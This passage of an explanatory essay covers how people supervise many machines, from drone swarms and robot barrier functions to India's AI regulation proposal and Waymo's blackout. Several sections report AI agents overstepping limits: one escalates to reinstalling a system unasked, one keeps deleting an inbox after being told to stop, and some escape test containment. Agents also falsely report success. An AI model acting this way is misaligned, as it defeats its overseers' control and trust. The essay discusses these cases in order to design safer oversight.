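They estimated the size of this effect with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, revising the plans as threats and targets changed. Three people used each of four versions of the planning software. The most automated version armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the person vetoed this within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

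Waiting reduced the predicted capacity by 36% to 67% in the busier sessions, depending on the software, with the smallest reduction for the most automated version. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the delay in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. These shares may be too high, because Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed if the person was inactive while it was present. Some of those people could have seen the problem and been working out what to do.

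The version that recommended schedule changes highlighted future periods when several drones would need attention at once. Unexpectedly, people became so absorbed in fixing these that they neglected drones that needed help immediately. Only three people used each version, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't establish a general pattern. The experiment also couldn't measure how long people took to switch between drones, because mouse clicks show when a person turns to a drone but not when she has remembered what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell therefore present their formula as an upper limit on capacity, not a forecast.

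### Commanding a whole swarm

These calculations assume that the supervisor deals with each machine separately. Commanding a swarm of 200 robots may take her no longer than commanding a swarm of 20, provided the robots can work out their own parts. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) gives three reasons to keep a person involved with a swarm that mostly runs itself. She can make up for weaknesses in its automation, supply information its sensors can't collect, and tell it when the goal changes. None of these necessarily requires her to command each robot.

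Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021), in *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, compare two ways for one operator to control a swarm of drones. Under direct control, the operator flies one drone and the others arrange themselves around it. Under indirect control, the operator marks an area on a digital map, and the drones decide among themselves which will patrol it and which will recharge. Saffre and colleagues conclude that direct control suits immediate movements and indirect control suits goals that last hours or days, so an operator could use both. Their design proposal is reasonable, but it is based on simulations and a discussion of operators' needs, which are weak evidence of how well people would perform.

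Direct control can still produce surprises. In one calculation, two drones hover 100 metres apart and are instructed to close the gap to 50. They accelerate at 10 metres per second squared to a speed of 10 metres per second and start braking only when they are 50 metres apart, so they overshoot to 40 metres, then swing between 40 and 60. An operator might try to reduce the swing by halving the acceleration, but this would widen it to between 30 and 70 metres, because the drones would also take longer to stop.

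In *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors*, Brown, Kerman and Goodrich studied how to change a swarm's collective behaviour. Their simulated swarm of 100 robots settles into one of two stable patterns, or attractors. In a flock, the robots travel in roughly the same direction, which is useful for reaching a place. In a torus, they circle a common centre, which is useful for watching it. Each robot avoids close neighbours, matches the direction of those within a certain radius and moves towards any others it can sense. When that radius is 8 units, a swarm that starts at random is about equally likely to form either pattern, so influencing some of the robots might switch the swarm from one to the other.

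The simulated operator influenced only some of the robots, which balanced the operator's commands against the influence of their neighbours. The operator could pull them towards a point or turn them to face it. Pulling worked well for changing a flock into a torus, in which the robots circle. When used to change a torus into a flock, pulling stretched the group out, and the robots usually went back to circling when it stopped. Turning them to face a distant point produced a lasting flock.

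When the operator tried to form a torus by turning the robots, some circled clockwise and others anticlockwise, so it couldn't form properly. After she stopped, the robots lined up with their neighbours and the torus appeared. Brown and colleagues cite this as an example of "neglect benevolence", a term earlier researchers used for cases where a swarm needs time to settle before it receives another command. An operator who judged the result too early would think her command had failed and might send another, which would keep the swarm from settling.

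Neglect benevolence complicates the idea of neglect time, because the swarm's performance improves for a while when the operator leaves it alone. She would need to know how long to wait, and to tell a swarm that is still settling from one that is stuck.

The operator had to influence many more robots directly in larger swarms, unless the other robots gave priority to neighbours that were following her. With that rule, the number she had to influence stayed roughly constant as the swarm grew from 100 to 400 robots. But a few faulty or captured robots could then redirect the whole swarm as easily as she could. Brown and colleagues reduced this risk by making robots wait until enough of their neighbours were following the operator, which also made the swarm slower to respond to her. They did not test the method with real robots or operators.

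### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

Cummings and Mitchell reported that people in earlier simulations had controlled between 1 and 12 drones, or up to eight ground robots. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, attempted much larger numbers in its OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude without qualification that one person can. They belonged to one of the teams that built the swarms and collected their data in November 2021 at the last of six field exercises, on an urban training site at Fort Campbell.

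The team's system could run about 200 real drones and ground robots, as well as simulated ones. The robots searched the site for information about an important target and then tried to secure the target. Printed tags stood for clues, civilians, enemies and bombs, and some enemies and bombs could disable a robot by radio.

A commander wearing a virtual reality headset directed the robots using a three-dimensional model of the site, without seeing the site itself. The team had prepared a phased plan, and the commander started each part when conditions seemed right. The commander could also order a tactic, such as surveying a building, and let the software choose nearby robots with suitable cameras. The robots planned their own routes, and charged drones could replace those with low batteries.

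These tactics closely resemble the plays that Miller and Parasuraman proposed. Kolling and colleagues use "swarm" only for robots whose group behaviour emerges from local rules, and contrast swarms with teams that have explicit goals, plans and different roles. Much of the OFFSET robots' behaviour fits the description of a team, because they had a central dispatcher and a written plan. The exercise is therefore better evidence for planning and calling plays than for herding.

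The researchers estimated the commanders' workload from wearable sensors and a noise meter. Every five seconds, neural networks used measurements such as heart-rate variability and posture to estimate mental, auditory and physical load. The algorithm combined these with an estimate of speech and a value for visual load, and classified the commander as overloaded if the total reached 60. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% were at or above 60. If each covers five seconds, that is about 32 minutes out of 17 hours.

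Adams and colleagues also say that workload crossed the threshold frequently, which can be consistent with the 3.2% figure if each episode was short. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams explains that workload exceeded the threshold for only a few minutes at a time. Thirty-two minutes would allow about ten three-minute episodes.

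The workload figure has some weaknesses. The researchers modeled the visual part instead of measuring it, although the commanders did much of their work by looking at a virtual scene. They had also trained the networks on a different task, a laboratory simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft. They had validated the method in other settings, but had no workload model of this exercise to check it against.

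The only two commanders had helped develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week. The exercise therefore shows that experts could direct a swarm this large, but not how much training other people would need or how much two people commanding at once would have helped. Although one person could command the swarm, other people changed the drones' batteries, and someone had to walk through the launch area with a device that revived drones the "enemy" had disabled.

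Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research, adding ground robots increased the supervisor's workload and often worsened overall results. She noted that drones meet fewer physical barriers than ground robots, which have to deal with kerbs. The improvement may therefore be partly due to the use of drones, as well as to better software.

In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams connects the result to delivery drones. To make deliveries at scale, a company would need one person to be responsible for many drones. But that person might spend most of a shift waiting for a rare fault, whereas the OFFSET commanders had a mission to direct. The exercise is therefore little help in judging whether a delivery supervisor would stay alert.

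### Herding AI agents

The US Army is paying for further work on the same problem. George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* describes a $966,836 project, running through 2028, that aims to let one or two people manage hundreds of robots but has not yet shown that they can. The researchers are designing software assistants to help operators interpret data, assign tasks and respond to threats, and are studying how much information a display can show before it overwhelms people. They are also using a video game in which players write simple rules for a fleet of spaceships defending a target. Many simulated trials can show which rules defend it best, but not how many robots a person can supervise during a real operation.

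Fan-out is harder to measure for software agents than for robots. METR's time horizons can't stand in for neglect time, because they measure how long tasks take humans, not how long an agent can work unattended. The simplest maze robot stopped when it needed help, but an agent may carry on and report success, so its neglect time can end without anyone noticing. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the largest source of delay was operators not noticing that a machine needed attention.

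Even so, the formula helps explain why faster agents may not increase output. Suppose the clinic's developer has agents that each work on a task for 12 minutes and then need 3 minutes of checking and new instructions. She can keep five busy, and together they complete one task every 3 minutes. If faster agents do the same work in 6 minutes, she can keep only three busy, and they still complete one task every 3 minutes because each task still takes 3 minutes of her time. Adding more agents won't help either. To increase her output, she has to spend less time on each task, which she could do by giving some of the checking to software, or by checking less and accepting more mistakes.

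Jeep Marshall, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, has written a series, *Herding Cats in the AI Age*, about running AI agents for his own writing, household and research. *The Stance* (Marshall, 2026), its introductory paper, reports 75 days of work with more than 270 Claude Code sessions, 498 registered tasks and over 8,000 saved changes. Marshall concludes that agents need military planning methods and industrial quality control more than greater intelligence.

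Marshall describes believable failures. Agents drift from the goal, leave the next agent unable to tell what they have finished, and repeat mistakes that earlier sessions had recorded. In one of his examples, work passes every review and then crashes the system 26 hours later because a field contains text instead of a number.

His totals average fewer than four sessions and more than 100 saved changes a day. They measure activity, but don't show how many agents he could supervise at once or what share of their mistakes he caught. He also reports 12 of the 14 predicted types of failure within 72 hours of introducing several agents. This supports his claim that coordination is difficult, but doesn't show that his remedies work better than others.

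One of Marshall's own experiments seems to count against his conclusion. He gave six AI systems identical instructions for a design task, and the quality of their designs varied greatly. He takes this as a reminder that the process determines the output, not the model. But since the instructions were the same, differences between the systems are a more obvious explanation, along with chance.

Despite the title of his series, Marshall's method is closer to setting boundary conditions than to herding a group as it moves. Each agent begins with a template, reference material and decisions he has already made. It has to pass one check before it starts and another before its work counts as finished, and the lessons from each session go into the next template. Marshall compares this to a toboggan running down a channel, and says that such channels work better than adding more rules to block bad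 actions, though his only evidence for this is his own experience.

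## Setting boundary conditions instead of giving commands

Marshall's toboggan run illustrates boundary setting well, because its walls only limit where the toboggan can go, while gravity moves it down the run. A supervisor who sets boundaries doesn't need to know the best route, which is an advantage if the machine is better than she is at finding routes. But she needs to know where the machine must not go, and something has to keep it from going there.

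### Polanyi's harness

In physics, boundary conditions are the facts about a particular situation that the general laws leave open. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi borrowed the term in *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968) to explain how machines can obey the laws of physics even though those laws don't account for what the machines are for. Steam in an engine expands by the same laws as steam from a kettle, but the cylinder leaves it only one way to expand, so it pushes a piston without anyone directing the molecules. Polanyi would say that the cylinder harnesses the steam. The engine is under "dual control", because its design determines its structure while physical laws determine what happens inside.

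Polanyi found the same arrangement in speech. A vocabulary shapes sounds into words and grammar shapes words into sentences, but grammar doesn't determine what anyone will say. Each level leaves something open that the level above it determines. The boundary also has to come from outside the process it limits. When Galileo rolled balls down a slope, he chose the angle himself, because the laws of mechanics couldn't determine it.

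People set boundaries for different reasons. A chemist puts a reaction in a test tube to study it, and has little interest in the tube. An engineer builds a cylinder to get useful work out of steam, and so cares most about the cylinder's design.

Polanyi wrote about boundaries to argue that living things can't be reduced to physics and chemistry. He gave no advice on supervising machines, and later writers who recommend boundaries for robots or AI are mostly not applying his theory. His boundaries turn matter into a useful machine, whereas a supervisor's limits mainly stop an already useful machine from doing harm. Unlike steam in a cylinder, an agent working towards a goal may also try several ways around an obstacle, even one its supervisor put there on purpose.

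Still, some of Polanyi's account is helpful to a supervisor. She can't work out an agent's limits from what it can do, so she has to take them from elsewhere, such as the law or her duties to patients. If she stores those limits in a file that the agent can edit, they are no longer outside the process they are meant to restrict. Polanyi also observed that when a machine breaks, the forces inside it escape the restriction unchanged. Likewise, an agent whose restrictions fail remains just as capable.

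### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, used boundaries to explain why companies have accidents when nobody in them has decided to take a large risk. After decades of studying industrial safety at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, Jens Rasmussen had come to distrust descriptions of work as a sequence of steps. Instructions leave many choices open, and the people who write them can't foresee local conditions, so in practice workers never follow them to the letter. Civil servants can even strike by following every rule exactly. Investigators can therefore easily find somebody who broke a rule before an accident, so Rasmussen was not surprised that reviews often named human error as a cause in 70–80% of cases.

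Rasmussen proposed picturing all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond one, the company fails economically. Beyond another, the workload becomes unacceptable to the people doing the job. The third is the limit of acceptable performance, and crossing it can cause an accident. People constantly try small variations within this space, which he compared to the random motion of gas molecules. But managers push for efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers look for ways to reduce their effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the third boundary.

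The same pressures affect supervision. Suppose the clinic's developer spends 20 minutes reviewing each piece of her agent's work. Her employer wants more features, and she wants to go home on time. If she shortens her reviews by 5% a month, they will last less than 11 minutes after a year, although no single month's change will seem important. She also has no clear signal to stop shortening them. As Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) explains, nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary is, so Rasmussen's diagram has a separate line for where people believe it is.

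Extra layers of protection can make the drift harder to see. Suppose one fault occurs each month, and two independent checks each catch 90% of faults. Together they let through 1%, or about one fault every eight years. If somebody stops doing one of the checks, a fault will get through every ten months on average, so work may seem normal for most of a year. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to decay wherever the pressure to save money dominates.

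One of Rasmussen's examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable, while time pressure and the design of the berths had affected how the crew docked it. Different people made these decisions at different times. The safety of each decision depended on the others, but none of these people could easily see how much of the safety margin the rest had already used. Rasmussen thought that if an extra precaution had prevented the final mistake in such a case, something else would very likely have set off the accident later.

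Besides Zeebrugge, Rasmussen cited court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. These reports are reasonable evidence that drift can lead to an accident, but they don't show how often it does, because companies that drift without having an accident don't end up in court. The model is also hard to test in advance, since he gave no general way to measure how close a company is to the boundary.

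Rasmussen recommended making the boundaries visible and letting people practise coping near them, instead of correcting every departure from a planned path. A wider safety margin may not help, because people adapt to it, as he thought they had with radar and anti-lock brakes. It may even make things worse if people then lose control more suddenly at the boundary. Safety campaigns move work away from the boundary only while they last. He therefore thought that working close to a known boundary could be safer than demanding a large margin that would erode unpredictably.

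### Safety as the enforcement of constraints

In the 2000s, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, built on Rasmussen's work, most fully in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints, such as "the doors must stay closed while the train is moving." In her account, an accident happens when the people and machines responsible for enforcing a constraint fail to do so. Those responsible include managers and regulators as well as the software that operates the doors.

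In Leveson's view, reliable parts are not enough to make a system safe. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the software mistook a signal caused by the jolt of the legs unfolding for touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The legs, sensors and software had each worked as designed, but nothing enforced the constraint that the engines must keep running until the lander is on the ground.

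Analysts using Leveson's method ask how each controller, whether a person or a program, might break a constraint. The controller might fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, act too early or too late, or continue an action for the wrong length of time. The cause is often a mistaken model of the situation. The lander's software, for example, applied a rule that was right for a spacecraft on the ground while the lander was still in the air.

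Enforcement therefore requires knowing how close the system is to the limit and having an action that can still keep it inside. Rasmussen made a similar point in 1997: "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." He wanted investigators to ask whether each decision-maker had information about the actual state of affairs in a form they could compare with the limits they were supposed to respect.

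### Keeping a robot away from a wall

Control engineers can turn a limit into a rule that a computer enforces many times a second. They choose a function h of the system's state x that is positive inside the limit, zero on it and negative outside. The safe set consists of all states for which

h(x) ≥ 0

A rule that acted only when h reached zero would be too late for a robot moving at full speed. The barrier condition limits the approach as well:

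dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. h may fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks in proportion to h and reaches zero when h does. Even if h falls as fast as the condition allows, it follows the curve h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is its starting value, and that curve approaches zero without crossing it.

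Suppose a robot is 10 metres from a wall and must stay at least 2 metres away. If d is its distance from the wall, then h = d − 2, which is 8. Driving straight at the wall at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so with α = 0.5 per second the condition becomes

−v ≥ −0.5 × 8

The robot's approach speed therefore may not exceed 4 metres per second. The limit falls as it gets closer:

| Distance from the wall | h | Highest permitted approach speed |
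|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8 m | 4 m/s |
| 6 m | 4 m | 2 m/s |
| 3 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 m | 0 m/s |

If the robot always approaches as fast as it is allowed to, it will be about 3.1 metres from the wall after four seconds and moving at roughly half a metre per second.

A person with a joystick or a planning program chooses where the robot goes and proposes a speed, and the computer changes that speed only if it is too high under the condition. At 10 metres, a proposal of 3 metres per second goes through unchanged, while one of 6 is reduced to 4. The robot may always drive away from the wall or along it. This is a pure example of boundary setting, because the engineer specifies only a margin and a value of α, and the robot may make any movement that meets the condition.

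To choose α, the engineer needs to know roughly how hard the robot can brake. A robot that follows the limit from 10 metres has to slow down at 2 metres per second squared at first. If the engineer set α to 2, the robot could approach at 16 metres per second, but it would have to brake at 32 metres per second squared, more than three times the acceleration of gravity.

### Three ways to hit the wall

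The mathematical guarantee holds only if the measurements and assumptions behind it are correct. Suppose a faulty sensor adds 3 metres to every distance. When the robot touches the wall, the computer will receive a reading of 3 metres and permit a speed of half a metre per second. The 2-metre margin can absorb an error of up to 2 metres, but it can't help with a glass wall that the sensor doesn't detect, because the computer has no distance to use.

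The model of the robot can be wrong too. The calculation assumes that the robot can always brake as hard as the condition requires. On a wet floor where it can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 16 metres to stop from 4 metres per second. It has only 10, so it hits the wall at about 2.4 metres per second, even though its sensor is accurate and the computer signals it to brake. Engineers can build slower braking and measurement errors into the condition, but they need to know how slippery the floor or how inaccurate the sensor could be.

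Finally, the limit itself may be wrong. In this example, h measures only the distance to the wall, so the robot may run into a person standing 5 metres from the wall. A limit can also be too strict. If the robot must stay 2 metres from both walls, it can't enter a corridor less than 4 metres wide, but it still satisfies the condition by waiting outside. The staff who need their deliveries will then have a good reason to shrink the margin or turn off the rule, which is a form of Rasmussen's drift in which people move the boundary instead of moving towards it.

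In the cases of the faulty sensor and the person in the way, the robot's log would record no breach of its limit. A supervisor therefore needs independent evidence of what happened, such as a report of the collision.

Software agents raise a further difficulty because many of their limits involve no distance. An agent either can or can't open the billing code, so it can't slow down as it gets closer. A budget is more like the wall, because an agent that could spend no more than a tenth of its remaining money each day would spend less as the money ran low. But nobody knows how to calculate h for "look after my students", so a condition like this can't replace the judgment that Baum and colleagues ask for in their agenda.

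### India's five principles

Governments also have to decide how much to specify. Rasmussen noted in 1997 that US regulators typically took 6 to 10 years to develop detailed safety rules, which was too slow to keep up with changing technology. US law also imposed a general duty on employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, but let them choose how. Critics feared that this duty was too loose to enforce.

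In January 2024 the Economic Advisory Council to India's Prime Minister published a working paper that proposes regulating AI mainly through boundaries. In *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani (2024) argue that AI is a complex adaptive system, meaning that its many parts interact and adapt, so nobody can predict the whole by studying the parts. Their other examples include ant colonies and cities, and the description would also fit Kelly's swarms. They conclude that regulators can't reliably sort AI systems by risk in advance, as the EU tries to do, and should set limits and adjust them as the technology changes. According to the paper's disclaimer, neither the Council nor the government endorses the authors' views.

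They take financial markets as a precedent, because regulators there manage a system whose movements they can't predict.

| Principle | What it would require for AI | Counterpart in financial markets |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails and partitions | Technical limits on each system, and barriers between systems | Margin requirements and limits on exposure |
| Overrides and authorisation chokepoints | Ways for people to halt a system, and approval by several people for high-risk actions | Circuit breakers that halt trading; insolvency law |
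| Transparency and explainability | Open licences for core algorithms, standard factsheets and regular audits | Audited accounts and disclosure rules |
| Distinct accountability | Liability settled in advance, and compulsory incident reports | Personal liability for company boards |
| A specialist regulator | A body that monitors systems, revises limits and keeps a national register of algorithms | Securities regulators in India and the US |

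Sanyal and colleagues want partitions around every AI system, whatever its apparent risk, so that a failure in one can't spread to others. They compare these partitions to firebreaks in a forest. Developers would run systems in isolated software containers and keep them apart from networks of connected devices. Sanyal and colleagues accept that this may mean never allowing an "internet of everything".

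A partition can stop a failure from spreading, but two hospitals that run the same model in separate containers may still make the same mistake on the same day, as may the survey drones that share software.

They want engineers to identify the points in a system's operation where a person could most usefully override it, by stopping or redirecting it. They recognise that the people doing this would need special skills, training and dedicated attention. These conditions are sensible, but Bainbridge's ironies suggest that they would be hard to maintain in a system that rarely failed.

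The comparison with markets is weakest on circuit breakers, where the proposal relies on it most. A stock exchange can use a circuit breaker because it calculates the index continuously and everyone knows the threshold. Sanyal and colleagues call for "technically defined thresholds" on AI systems but don't say what a regulator would measure. A trading halt also usually gives people time to think, whereas stopping an AI system that helps run a power grid could itself be dangerous. Sanyal and colleagues concede that markets have no parallel to AI that improves itself.

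They also rely on some of the risk assessment that they reject. High-risk actions would need approval from several people, and their section on accountability suggests sorting sectors and applications by level of risk. A regulator that set boundaries would therefore still have to judge risk. This doesn't defeat the proposal, since it might be easier to judge which actions are dangerous than to predict how AI will develop.

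### How people received the proposal

*CAS Regulations for AI*, a column in the newspaper Mint, called the approach refreshingly novel and supported a specialist regulator, but objected to most of the other principles. It argued that partitions would be virtually impossible to introduce because developers build AI products from shared components. A government could still isolate weapons or power grids, but only by building their systems from scratch and giving up much of the benefit of existing work. This objection is strong against requiring separate technology for each system, but weaker against requiring separate containers, since two containers can run copies of the same component.

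The column also questioned human oversight, arguing that people are slower than machines and sometimes biased. Speed matters in an emergency that lasts seconds, as Bainbridge recognised, but much less for approving a high-risk action that can wait an hour.

On accountability, the column pointed out that people can now connect services from several companies without writing code, so there may be no single person or company to hold responsible for the result. It also questioned whether explanations are always worth the loss of performance they can involve. If software reads medical scans much more accurately than doctors, a patient may prefer accuracy to an explanation. These objections suggest that the principles need different versions for different uses, and somebody would again have to judge the risks.

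*Potential approach for Artificial Intelligence governance in India*, a lawyer's article in Bar and Bench, likened the five principles to seven that earlier Indian bodies had recommended, and said it remained to be seen what the government would do. Officials disagreed among themselves. Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasted the proposal with the "light touch approach" preferred by the IT ministry, the main technology regulator.

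India's later AI guidelines were closer to the ministry's position. According to Hindustan Times' *Building a governance framework for AI*, they adopted "innovation over restraint" as a principle and suggested relying on existing regulation, some legal amendments, and voluntary measures such as industry codes. Tech Policy Press' *India’s New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* criticised them as hands-off. The proposal has therefore had a clearer influence on discussion than on policy, and nobody has tested its partitions on a national scale.

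### Restricting one agent at a time

In April 2026, Jia'an Liu of the United Nations University's institute in Macau argued for boundaries around individual agents. Liu's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* describes an agent that has to find an old email. When its search fails, it writes a script. The script fails because some software is missing, so the agent installs the software, which conflicts with another program. It then changes that program too, and may eventually reinstall the whole system without asking. Each step seems a reasonable response to the one before, even though the user only wanted an email.

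Liu recommends giving an agent the fewest permissions it needs and running it in an isolated environment. An agent that could only read and search email would have stopped when its first search failed, because it couldn't have written a script. For riskier actions, he would rather block the agent until it has approval than instruct it to ask, much as some developers trust automatic checks more than written guidance. He cites a widely reported case in which an agent managing someone's inbox began deleting messages and didn't stop when told to. He also wants organisations to keep logs and be able to interrupt an agent and undo its changes.

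Liu and the Indian proposal agree on isolation and human approval, but they set the limits at different levels. An organisation that follows Liu can fit an agent's permissions to its job by listing what the agent may do and forbidding everything else, including dangerous actions that nobody has thought of. A national regulator that sets limits for thousands of products knows much less about each job, so it would find such a list harder to write. But an organisation can't control how its agents affect systems elsewhere, a problem the Indian proposal at least addresses.

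Tight permissions also make an agent less useful. If the missing software was harmless, the user now has to install it or approve the installation. Liu accepts this drawback and argues that people may have to make agents "less free" if they want to use them widely. His case is plausible, but he supports it with examples and other people's security research, and doesn't measure how many failures his restrictions would prevent or how much work they would stop. A longer report followed in July (Liu 2026, *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*). Engineers now use "harness" for the software around a model that runs it as an agent, which is close to Polanyi's use of the word.

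### Boundaries that did not hold

During tests in 2026, some AI agents acted outside the environments their developers had meant to keep them in. Nguyen (2026), in *Who May Command?*, attributes this mainly to failures of configuration and containment, meaning that the testers had chosen a limit but hadn't built a system that enforced it.

A test environment is what Polanyi would call a test-tube boundary. The testers are studying the agent, so they may pay less attention to the environment around it. They also resemble the workers in Rasmussen's model, who are wrong about where the boundary is. Nothing will correct their mistake as long as the agent has no reason to approach the gap between the boundary they believe in and the real one.

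An agent that keeps trying different methods is more likely to find a gap in a barrier than one that makes a single random error. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the barrier. One attempt will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is about 63%. A barrier that contains occasional mistakes may therefore be too weak for a persistent agent, even one that isn't trying to escape.

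In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to "draw a line in the sand" to keep humans in control of AI. Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* suggested that the metaphor was badly chosen after an incident of this kind. The criticism is fair, because a line in the sand marks a limit without enforcing it.

The failures are good evidence against relying on a single unchecked boundary, but not against using boundaries at all. A configuration mistake can be corrected, and testers who relied on instructions alone would have had even less to stop an agent. Testers can attack the boundary before they put an agent inside it, and test it again whenever they change the environment or use a more capable agent. They can add a second barrier that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, and keep passwords and other valuable access out of the environment so that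 an agent that gets out can do less. Because a boundary can't direct an agent that has already crossed it, testers also need an alarm outside the boundary and a plan for responding to it.

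## What happens when conditions exceed the system's limits

Plans, alarms and limits mostly cover events that somebody foresaw. How a system copes with other events depends on its resilience, but engineers use that word for several abilities. A system can be strong in one of them and weak in another, so readers can't easily judge a claim that some form of supervision makes a system "more resilient" unless they know which ability it refers to.

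### Four meanings of resilience

David Woods's *Four concepts for resilience* (2015) sorts uses of the word "resilience" into four groups. Rebound means returning to normal after damage, as when repair crews restore a town's power the morning after a storm. Robustness means withstanding the disturbances that designers planned for, as when power lines stay up in winds below a certain speed. Graceful extensibility is Woods's term for stretching to meet a surprise. In a town's first ice storm, for example, the utility might borrow crews and equipment from its neighbours. Sustained adaptability means staying able to change over many years, as the weather, the demand for power and the technology change.

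Improving one of these can make another worse. Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts* notes that composite power poles are more robust than wooden ones, but cost more and make it harder to rebound. Increasing robustness can also reduce graceful extensibility. In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), Woods cites research showing that systems optimised for the disturbances their designers expected tend to be fragile to other disturbances.

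### Asking for help before capacity runs out

Every team and machine has limited resources, so each can handle only a certain range of events. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events push it past that range. A team or machine is saturated when current demands use up all its capacity. To avoid collapse, it needs spare capacity or help from others, and has to start looking for that help well before it is saturated.

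Suppose a fire commander has ten crews, a growing fire needs one more crew every 5 minutes, and reinforcements take 30 minutes to arrive. If she calls for them when five crews are still free, she commits the last one after 25 minutes and the reinforcements arrive just as she needs another. If she waits until only two are free, she will be short of crews for 15 minutes. She therefore has to call while half her crews are still free, when the fire may not yet look serious enough to justify it.

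Her neighbours also have to be willing to help. A fire station that sends crews elsewhere leaves its own district with less protection, and it may look worse on its performance targets. Woods calls the necessary commitment reciprocity, meaning that one unit gives up some of its limited resources now and trusts that others will do the same when it is in trouble.

Woods describes several ways a system can break down when conditions exceed its limits. It may respond too slowly to keep up as problems multiply, which he calls decompensation. Groups may work at cross-purposes, each doing its job in a way that makes another's harder. An organisation may keep using a method that no longer suits the conditions, sometimes explaining away evidence that it has stopped working.

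The evidence for this theory comes from case studies of hospitals, armies, space missions and companies that run large websites. The theory is easier to illustrate than to test, because anyone looking back at a collapse can conclude that the system had too little graceful extensibility. It can be used to make predictions only if somebody measures the remaining capacity beforehand. Woods proposes comparing what a unit still has available with what current and coming events will demand.

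### A blackout in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo was running driverless taxis there. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it should go.

According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo manager told city supervisors that the cars had few problems early in the blackout. As it continued into the evening, they encountered more dark traffic lights and sent more requests. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers on already congested streets.

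Once remote staff are nearly saturated, a small increase in demand can create a growing backlog. Suppose they can answer 10 requests a minute. They keep up with 8 a minute, but at 12 a minute the backlog grows by 2 every minute, so after an hour 120 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to reach the front. If requests then fall back to 8 a minute, the staff need another hour to clear the backlog. Staffing that works on an ordinary day can therefore fail in a blackout, which makes many cars need help at once.

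Waymo introduced the confirmation checks when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. Woods would probably call the checks an outdated approach, because the fleet had grown since then. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

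In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. Staff might then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Smith also speculated that a poor method of sorting and assigning requests could make delays compound, though he had no inside knowledge of Waymo's method.

The city also needed help from Waymo. Its emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Police were already directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and first responders had to move stalled cars, in effect serving as Waymo's backup when the city had little capacity to spare.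 Both sides later agreed that Waymo relied too much on first responders to remove its cars, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

Waymo eventually paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars don't need to contact remote staff about each dark light. In the invented example, the same staff could keep up if such a message eliminated half of the 12 requests a minute.

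### Where people helped and where they slowed things down

People added capacity when their decisions covered many cars or junctions. Pausing the service took a whole fleet off the streets, and police could adjust to traffic that no signal was controlling. Answering each car individually caused delays, though some of these checks may have prevented crashes. Waymo's decision to reduce them suggests only that it now thinks the cars can manage without most of them in an outage.

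How much harm the stoppages did is also unclear. Waymo told California's regulator at a January meeting that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In a filing to the same regulator, San Francisco cited three events in which the cars directly affected the fire department's response, and acknowledged that its records were incomplete.

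A single case like this can show that a type of failure is possible, but not how often it happens or whether the city would have had fewer delays if human drivers had made the same trips. We also can't tell whether Waymo would have done better with twice the staff, fewer checks or an earlier pause, because Waymo tried none of these that evening. Much of the account comes from Waymo, which has an interest in how people judge it.

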